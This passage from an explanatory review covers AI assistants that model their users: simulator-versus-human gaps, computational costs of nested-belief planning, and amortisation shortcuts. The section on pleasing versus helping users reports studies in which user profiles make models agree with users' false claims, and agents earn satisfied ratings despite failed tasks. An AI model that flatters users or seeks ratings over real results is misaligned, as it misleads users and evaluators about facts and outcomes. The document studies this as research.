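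None of the methods significantly improved the models' work on mathematics, physics, coding or document editing with simulated users. Some significantly improved their counselling and emotional support, and the best ones raised GPT-4o's average rating for counselling from 7.37 to 7.58. But two methods that retrained Llama significantly lowered its ratings for ethics.

The researchers also had 100 people talk to several versions of one model at once and rank the responses. They showed no significant preference. Among the GPT-4o versions, the top one was ranked first 29.1% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the unmodified model.

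These results are compatible with the gains from the coding agent's record, because the four methods trained a general skill and gave the model no new information about the person it was talking to. In contrast, the second coding agent could draw on 20 earlier sessions, and Zeng and colleagues trained their assistant on replies in the task itself. Gong and colleagues also used old models. Newer models are much better at modelling what others know, so general methods may improve them even less.

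### Simulated users are too easy

Most of the gains in this section come from tests with simulated users, which differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in customer service. It compared 451 people, who played customers in 165 tasks, with 31 simulators that dealt with the same agent. Its first author, Xuhui Zhou, is also the first author of the paper on the coding agent.

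The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, volunteered more details at once and rarely blamed the agent for its mistakes. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from customers simulated by GPT-4o. More capable models did not necessarily simulate customers more realistically. When the researchers wrote a prompt to correct some of these differences, the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

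*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the user. The study also compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an assistant developed with them may serve these groups less well.

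It is unclear whether this gap makes user models look better or worse than they are. Real users leave out more, so a user model has more to fill in. But the simulated developers in the coding tests were unusually consistent. The researchers used GPT-5 to rewrite the messages in the earlier sessions to match each profile, and the simulated user then followed the same profile. A real developer's habits are probably harder to learn from 20 sessions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also caution that their findings on customer service may not extend to coding.

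An assistant that predicts replies faces a more direct problem, because it learned from the same simulator that later tested it. Real people are hard to predict. Jin and colleagues had three leading models predict users' next messages, and a judge scored the predictions an average of 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real messages. Giving the models the users' private notes raised the average only to 30.6. Zeng and colleagues' trained assistant scored between 42 and 47 on a comparable scale when predicting its simulated user's replies, although the tasks and judges differed. Its rule for when to revise also checks for phrases that were common in simulated replies, such as "double-check". An unhappy real user may use other words or not mention the problem at all.

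Better simulators may narrow the gap. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) gave a simulated computer user an explicit memory, intentions and states such as frustration. The simulated user matched 59.8% of people's recorded actions, compared with 53.7% for a model simply told to act like a user. Some of the mismatches were probably reasonable alternatives, since people can reach the same result in different ways.

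### Pleasing the user or helping them

User simulators often also rate the assistant, and their ratings tend to be generous. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the customer-service agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again. If designers train or select an assistant for such ratings, it could learn to please people without helping them.

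The coding tests show a possible sign of this. With the second agent, the simulated developers' average satisfaction rose from 2.57 to 3.62 out of 5. Most of that increase probably reflects better work, because satisfaction was closely linked to whether the agent solved the task. But the rate of failed tasks with a highly satisfied user also rose, from 8.8% to 21.5%.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues treat this rise as an improvement and call it a "good-effort bonus". They examined 44 such cases by hand. In 61% of them, the simulated user valued a systematic investigation with clear reasoning, and in the other 39%, clear communication and visible progress. The researchers concluded that the users were rewarding good work rather than being misled about the result.

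The researchers do not state what the percentages are shares of, and the size of the increase depends on this. The 44 cases suggest that they are shares of the failed tasks, since 21.5% of about 200 failures is 43. If so, the number of satisfied users with a failed task rose only from about 36 to 43 out of 500, because the second agent failed half as often. If the percentages are shares of all tasks, the number rose from 44 to about 108.

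User satisfaction after a failed task is harmless if the user knows it failed. The simulated developers had the full description of the problem, but a real developer might assume that a friendly, well-explained change had fixed it. This is a version of the problem Lang and colleagues describe, in which an evaluator rewards what they believe happened.

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, provide stronger evidence of harm. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, most of which invited the assistant to endorse a false or doubtful claim. They counted how often 14 models agreed with a user they should have corrected or questioned.

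Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 3.87 points.

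Other work has similar findings, with exceptions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement with users, but not in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether assistants confirm memories they don't have, such as a conversation that never took place.

The reward can encourage agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of these instructions explicitly rewarded agreement, and the one for social harmony favoured answers that avoid correcting the user, even on facts. A small model trained on 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on their opposites. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that the problem can occur,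 but not how common it is. People's own judgements seem to encourage agreement less. In three large datasets of human comparisons, the preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable than the others.

The danger of flattery probably depends on what the user model contains and whether anything else checks the assistant's answers. A record of someone's preferred software libraries is unlikely to make an agent flatter them, and automatic tests show whether the code works. An assistant that gives advice on health or relationships may know the user's opinions, and no automatic test checks its advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction. That is easier if a separate agent holds the profile and the main assistant can consult it about how to phrase an answer, but not about whether the user is right.

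## What does modelling people cost in computation, and can the cost be cut?

An agent that calculates exactly what a person might mean can need billions of steps to interpret one example. Designers have found several ways to reduce this, mostly through amortisation, which means doing a large calculation in advance and storing or learning its results so that each later use takes little computation. In the best cases, the agent then responds within milliseconds and loses little accuracy. But some of these methods work only for small problems, and someone still has to run the large calculation in advance.

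### Where the steps come from

Working through four patterns and four strings by hand takes a few minutes. In larger cases, the exact teacher-aware calculation considers every program the user might have in mind, then every string the user could have shown for it, and then every program that each string would fit. With |W| programs and |U| strings, Pu and colleagues give the running time as proportional to

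|W| · |U| · |W| = |W|² · |U|.

With 350 regular expressions and a sample of 2,000 strings, the computation takes 350² × 2,000 = 245 million steps for each example the user types. With 3,500 expressions, it takes a hundred times as many, or 24.5 billion. A processor that does a billion simple steps per second would need about a quarter of a second in the first case and 24.5 seconds in the second.

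A system can avoid some of this work by storing results. The number of expressions that fit a string doesn't depend on which expression the user has in mind, so the system can count them once and reuse the count. Pu and colleagues' exact system stores some results, but it was still too slow for their live trial.

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation for a different reason. In the word search by Peltola and colleagues, an informative teacher considers which words the system might ask about after each answer. If the system can ask about K words and the teacher looks T questions ahead, there are K^T paths to consider for each answer the teacher could give now. With 100 words, there are 100 paths when looking one question ahead and 100 million when looking four ahead.

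A system that learns from such a teacher has to solve the teacher's whole planning problem for every possible target each time it updates on an answer.

### Why the general problem is hard

An assistant that doesn't know the person's goal has to plan under uncertainty. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts without seeing everything that matters. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory. Omid Madani and colleagues showed in 2003 that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan is good enough when the number of steps is unlimited.

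These results cover POMDPs in general. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), by Alan Fern and colleagues, proves that the special case of helping someone with a hidden goal is also PSPACE-complete, even if the goal is the only thing hidden and every action has a predictable result. These are all worst-case results, so an agent can still find good plans in many tasks.

Beliefs about beliefs add more possibilities. Suppose the car site recognises two kinds of customer, and every probability is rounded to the nearest 10%. The site can then hold 11 different beliefs about which kind a customer is. The customer's belief about the site gives a probability to each of those 11, so there are 184,756 possible beliefs. For the site's belief about the customer's belief, there are more than 10⁴⁶.

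The general model of such problems is the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, in which an agent has beliefs about the physical world and about other agents, including what they believe and prefer (*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, 2011). *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) gives three reasons why these problems take so much computation to solve: there are too many possible beliefs, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, and nesting one agent's beliefs inside another's makes both problems worse.

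The number of plans grows quickly even without nesting. If a site can ask any of 100 yes-or-no questions, a plan for four questions has to specify the first question, a second for each possible answer, and so on. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices, so there are 100¹⁵ = 10³⁰ possible plans.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the first problem by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level instead of all of them, but their method doesn't reduce the number of plans. Peltola and colleagues note that such sampling methods scale poorly even to medium-sized problems, and that most recent work on I-POMDPs had used only toy examples. Their own system avoids much of this computation because it has no outside world to track, and because the teacher it models assumes a literal learner, so the nesting stops there.

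Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in *Intentional Communication* (2011) that the difficulty of communication depends on features of the situation, so researchers should look for the restrictions that make it tractable. For example, the car site can do the whole calculation almost instantly when there are only two kinds of customer.

People may also avoid the full calculation. *Recipient design in human communication* asks whether speakers adapt to a listener by taking the listener's perspective or by using simple heuristics. For example, a speaker might give driving directions to a supermarket just because the listener is in a car. An agent could use such cues with very little computation, but it would sometimes misjudge the listener.

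### Averaging the next questions

Peltola and colleagues shorten the teacher's planning by replacing all the words the system might ask about next with one "virtual" word, an average of the numbers that represent those words, weighted towards the most likely ones. Each simulated step then branches only on whether the teacher says yes or no. For each answer the teacher could give now, looking T questions ahead takes 2^(T−1) paths, so looking four questions ahead takes eight paths instead of 100 million.

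The system can also reuse these paths, because they depend on how a literal learner chooses its questions, and the target only affects each path's value to the teacher. The system simulates the paths once, stores how likely each word is to come up, and recalculates only the value of each path for every possible target. Planning inside every update then takes much less computation.

The averaging is exact if the learner's next question is certain. Otherwise it can hide important differences. Suppose the target is "pear" and the next question is equally likely to be about "apple" or "hammer". A teacher might say yes to the first and no to the second, but the simulation replaces both with an imaginary word halfway between them. Peltola and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy this loses, but the simulated pairs that gained from planning three or four questions ahead used this shortcut.

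### Working out the person's best response

Another shortcut reduces the number of choices without losing accuracy. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies assistance games in which a person and a robot cook together. Only the person knows the recipe. At each step, each can add an ingredient or do nothing, and both earn 1 point if they make the right dish.

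The standard method plans for both of them at once. At every step, it considers each action the robot could take, combined with each rule the person could follow, such as "add tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich". If the person has A_H possible actions, the robot has A_R and there are G possible goals, the number of combinations is

A_H^G · A_R.

With two ingredients, the person and the agent each have three actions. Three recipes then give 3³ × 3 = 81 combinations per step, and six recipes give 2,187.

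Malik and colleagues realised that most of these rules are a waste of time. The person knows the recipe and wants the same result as the robot, so for any plan the robot might follow, the person's best action can be calculated directly. The method takes a candidate plan, which says what the robot does now and how it will respond to each of the person's actions. If actions have predictable results, the plan's value for a given recipe is

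V(plan, recipe) = reward now + γ · max V(rest of the plan after a, recipe),

where the maximum is over the person's actions a, and γ is the discount factor. The method averages this value over the possible recipes and picks the best plan. Only the robot's three actions remain to compare at each step, however many recipes there are. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal, because the discarded rules could never beat the best response.

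| Recipes | Combinations per step, standard method | Time, standard method | Time, shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the shorter method is about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. But a third ingredient raises its running time to five seconds, so the amount of computation still grows quickly with the number of actions. The standard method failed to finish that case in two hours. For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues added the same idea to approximate planning methods and solved a problem with about 10¹⁰ states.

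The plans this calculation produces involve teaching. In one case, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. If they want soup, they add tomatoes straight away. If they want a sandwich, they do nothing for a turn, because bread goes into both dishes and adding it could mislead the robot. The robot infers from the pause that they want a sandwich, since someone who wanted soup would have added tomatoes.

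Real people may not pause like this. In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the person taught this way, even if the person made mistakes. When the person chose actions without considering what the robot would learn, success fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if they also made mistakes. Designers can make the plan account for human mistakes without extra computation by replacing the maximum in the formula with an average based on Boltzmann rationality. But the method still assumes that the person anticipates the robot's responses. A pilot study found some encouraging signs that people teach robots this way, though Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

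### One ranking for every example

Pu and colleagues avoid teacher-aware calculation during live use by running the exact system in advance and condensing its answers into a single ranking of all the programs. When a user types an example, an ordinary fast synthesiser finds programs that fit it, and their system picks the highest-ranked one.

To build the ranking, they:

1. take each program in turn and work out which example an informative teacher would give for it
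2. ask the exact system to rank the programs that fit this example, and store the result
3. add the teacher's next-best example and repeat, up to a set number of examples
4. start with all the programs in random order, then repeatedly pick two programs from a stored ranking and swap them in the overall order if they are the wrong way round
5. stop when the number of swaps settles down.

As an alternative to swapping, they train a small neural network to score each program. They use the same loss that developers use to train reward models, but apply it to pairs of programs instead of pairs of responses.

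For a single example, one ranking can reproduce the exact system's order perfectly. The proof is short. The calculation starts with a table M that has a 1 wherever a string u fits a program w, and a 0 everywhere else. Each round only divides whole rows or whole columns by their totals. After any number of rounds, each entry therefore has the form

P(w | u) = M(u, w) · r(u) · c(w),

where r(u) combines all the divisions of that row and c(w) all the divisions of that column. If two programs w and w′ both fit the string, then

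P(w | u) / P(w′ | u) = c(w) / c(w′).

The string no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the two programs rank in the same order for every string that fits both.

In the four-pattern case, c(w) is 1 divided by the pattern's column total in the literal learner's table. It is 3 for "two 0s, 1s", 2 for "single 0", 1.2 for "0s, one 1" and 0.43 for "0s, any 1s". After the string 01, the last two patterns still fit, and their c(w) values are in the same ratio as their probabilities in the final table, 74% and 26%. So when there is only one example, a teacher-aware learner behaves exactly like a literal learner that starts with a suitable preference among the patterns.

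The proof holds at any depth of mutual reasoning, but deeper reasoning may not be worth the computation. When Pu and colleagues simulated random tables, more than 80% of the program pairs that eventually settled into a fixed order were already in that order after the first teacher-aware round.

The proof fails when the user gives several examples. Each example rules out some programs, which changes the column totals for the next one, so c(w) depends on the examples already given. The exact system may then rank program A above B after some examples and B above A after others, and no single ranking can match both.

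Pu and colleagues measured the loss by replaying examples from the earlier human trials. The table shows how often each system found the target:

| Task | Program that the person was teaching | Exact system | Ranking by swaps | Ranking by neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns | Literal | 74.8% | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| Grid patterns | Teacher-aware | 91.8% | 49.8% | 86.9% |
| Regular expressions | Literal | 88.3% | 81.7% | 35.0% |
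| Regular expressions | Teacher-aware | 81.7% | 68.3% | 28.3% |

The better ranking for each task performs fairly close to the exact system, but the worse one loses most of the benefit. The neural network probably did better on the grid because it could learn from 17,976 patterns there, but from only 350 regular expressions in the other task. A designer would have to test both methods to find out which suits a new task.

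The rankings ran more than 100 times as fast as the exact system and took about as long as the literal program. The live trial, which had 3,500 expressions, used the ranking by swaps as its fast approximation. But the exact system still has to produce the training data. At 24.5 seconds per example, producing one example for each of the 3,500 expressions would take about 24 hours. Pu and colleagues expect this step to be the bottleneck in larger tasks, and suggest producing the data with approximate methods that consider only a sample of programs.

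### Learning a substitute for a slow user model

Some models of people are slow to use even without nested beliefs. One model from cognitive science predicts where people searching a drop-down menu will look next, given the limits of their eyesight and memory. It has no formula for the probability of a given eye movement, so a system that wants to identify the kind of user it is dealing with has to simulate many kinds and compare their behaviour with what it has observed. An earlier study used 700 hours of processor time on a single such inference, and even that was probably not enough for a settled answer.

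Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2022), in *Differentiable User Models*, train a neural network to replace this process. They simulate about 1,000 users in advance and train the network to predict the rest of each user's behaviour from part of it. The network summarises the behaviour it is given as a short list of numbers, with some uncertainty, and predicts the user's next action from that summary. For a new user, it needs only a quick calculation and no further simulations.

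Given one observed search, the network predicted 95.3% of simulated users' actions correctly, compared with 97.0% for the original model it replaced, which had each user's true characteristics. But a model of the average user predicted 92.1%, so a personal model could improve accuracy only slightly.

Hämäläinen and colleagues then built an assistant that suggests which of eight submenus to open. It starts helping after a user fails to find the item in the first submenu.

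| Assistant's user model | Search time saved | Computing time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 45.7% | 8.5 milliseconds |
| Standard transformer network | 38.8% | 1.1 milliseconds |
| Two methods that retrain for each user | 14.3% and 16.8% | 1,175 and 1,053 milliseconds |
| Perfect knowledge of the target | 46.0% | – |

Users moved their eyes about every 300 milliseconds, so the two slowest methods couldn't update in time. In the earlier test, they had predicted actions about as well as the main method after nine searches, so their slowness probably explains much of the difference.

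All the users were simulated, and the researchers assumed that a highlighted menu item would attract a user's attention and seem more relevant. Real people may ignore suggestions. The network's summary is also harder to interpret than the original model's settings, such as how long a user's eyes rest on an item.

A substitute also inherits errors from the model it imitates. When Hämäläinen and colleagues made about 35% of the simulated eye movements random, a network trained only on this faulty data predicted 85% to 87% of actions correctly. Adding the faulty data to correct data improved predictions when the correct data came from fewer than 200 users, but worsened them when it came from more. Random errors are relatively easy to average out, though. The researchers say they still need to test errors that follow a pattern, which are probably more common in models of people.

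### Paying during training

The Minecraft assistant by Laidlaw and colleagues could not use the method from the cooking game, which evaluates a plan for each possible goal, because no computer could list 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. AssistanceZero instead predicts the contents of each of the building site's 1,100 spaces separately. With ten possibilities per space, it stores 11,000 probabilities. This loses information about which blocks go together, but placing or breaking a block changes only one space, so the assistant can still calculate the expected reward of that action.

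The search is also simplified, because there are more than 20,000 possible actions. It first chooses a type of action, such as placing a block, and then a location and a kind of block. Laidlaw and colleagues also wrote a simplified simulator that can run about 100 times as fast as Minecraft.

Most of the computation is in training. The paper's appendix lists 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in each of 256 copies of the game. That is 8.2 million steps, or about 5,500 games of the maximum length. The assistant ran 100 simulations to choose each action, or 819 million in total. The simulated person also plans by searching, which adds more computation. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how long training took or what it cost.

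Once the assistant is trained, it needs very little. In the main tests it ran 20 simulations per action, roughly what a GeForce 1080 Ti, an ordinary graphics card for gaming, could manage in real time. It helped the simulated person just as much without any search. The instructions for the published code, in PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, suggest turning off the search on computers without a graphics card. (They also load an assistant labelled with the number 2000, so the released version may have trained for more than the 500 rounds in the paper.)

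Laidlaw and colleagues conclude from the test without search that extra computation during use doesn't fully explain why AssistanceZero beat PPO, the standard algorithm. But AssistanceZero also used much more computation in training. The PPO assistant trained for 4.9 million steps and ran its network about once per step to choose actions, while AssistanceZero ran its network up to 167 times as often in total. PPO might have done better with more training, but it got into the habit of doing almost nothing early on, which suggests that extra steps alone would not have been enough.

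### When does the time saved repay the cost?

A human model pays for itself once the time it saves people is worth more than the cost of building and running it:

uses needed = (cost of human data + cost of training) / (value of time saved per use − cost of computing per use)

Time people spend waiting for the agent reduces the time saved. For a rough calculation, suppose an hour of a person's time is worth $20 and an hour of processor time costs $0.05.

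In the word search, participants answered up to 630 questions in an average of 75 minutes, including practice, or about seven seconds per question. In the trial with 350 regular expressions, people gave the teacher-aware program 2.4 fewer examples on average. If an example also takes seven seconds, the program saves people about 17 seconds per task, worth roughly nine cents.

Suppose the saving is the same with 3,500 expressions. An exact system that stores no results would make people wait 24.5 seconds after each of about three examples, so they would lose more time than they saved. A ranking avoids this wait. Producing its training data would take 24 hours of computing and cost about $1.20, which the savings from 13 tasks would cover. The ranking needs no human data, because the model of the teacher comes from theory.

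A delay can rule out a method that is otherwise affordable. At these prices, the 700 hours of computing for one menu user would cost $35. If the result saved as much time as the fast substitute did, about 2.2 seconds per search, the time saved would cover that cost after roughly 2,900 searches. But the computation would take 29 days on a single processor. The agent mentioned earlier that planned each action for a minute would have to save a person more than eight answers per action to make up for the wait. By contrast, a second agent added 17 cents to a coding session, which is worth only about 30 seconds of someone's time at $20 an hour.

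The Minecraft assistant also needed human data from 18 recorded games, half of which involved two people. If each game took 20 minutes, about as long as people needed to build most of a house alone, the recordings took nine hours of people's time, worth $180 at $20 an hour. If the assistant cuts building time by 27%, as it cut the simulated person's building actions, it saves 5.4 minutes per house, worth $1.80, and the savings cover the cost of the recordings after 100 houses.

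Every $1,000 of training adds another 556 houses to the number players must build before the assistant repays its cost. Laidlaw and colleagues trained eight assistants in order to choose among their human models, so at $1,000 each, players would have to build about 4,500 houses. Players of a popular game could build that many in a day, because they can all share one assistant. But if each player needed a human model based on nine hours of their own games, each would have to build 100 houses to recover the cost of the recordings alone.
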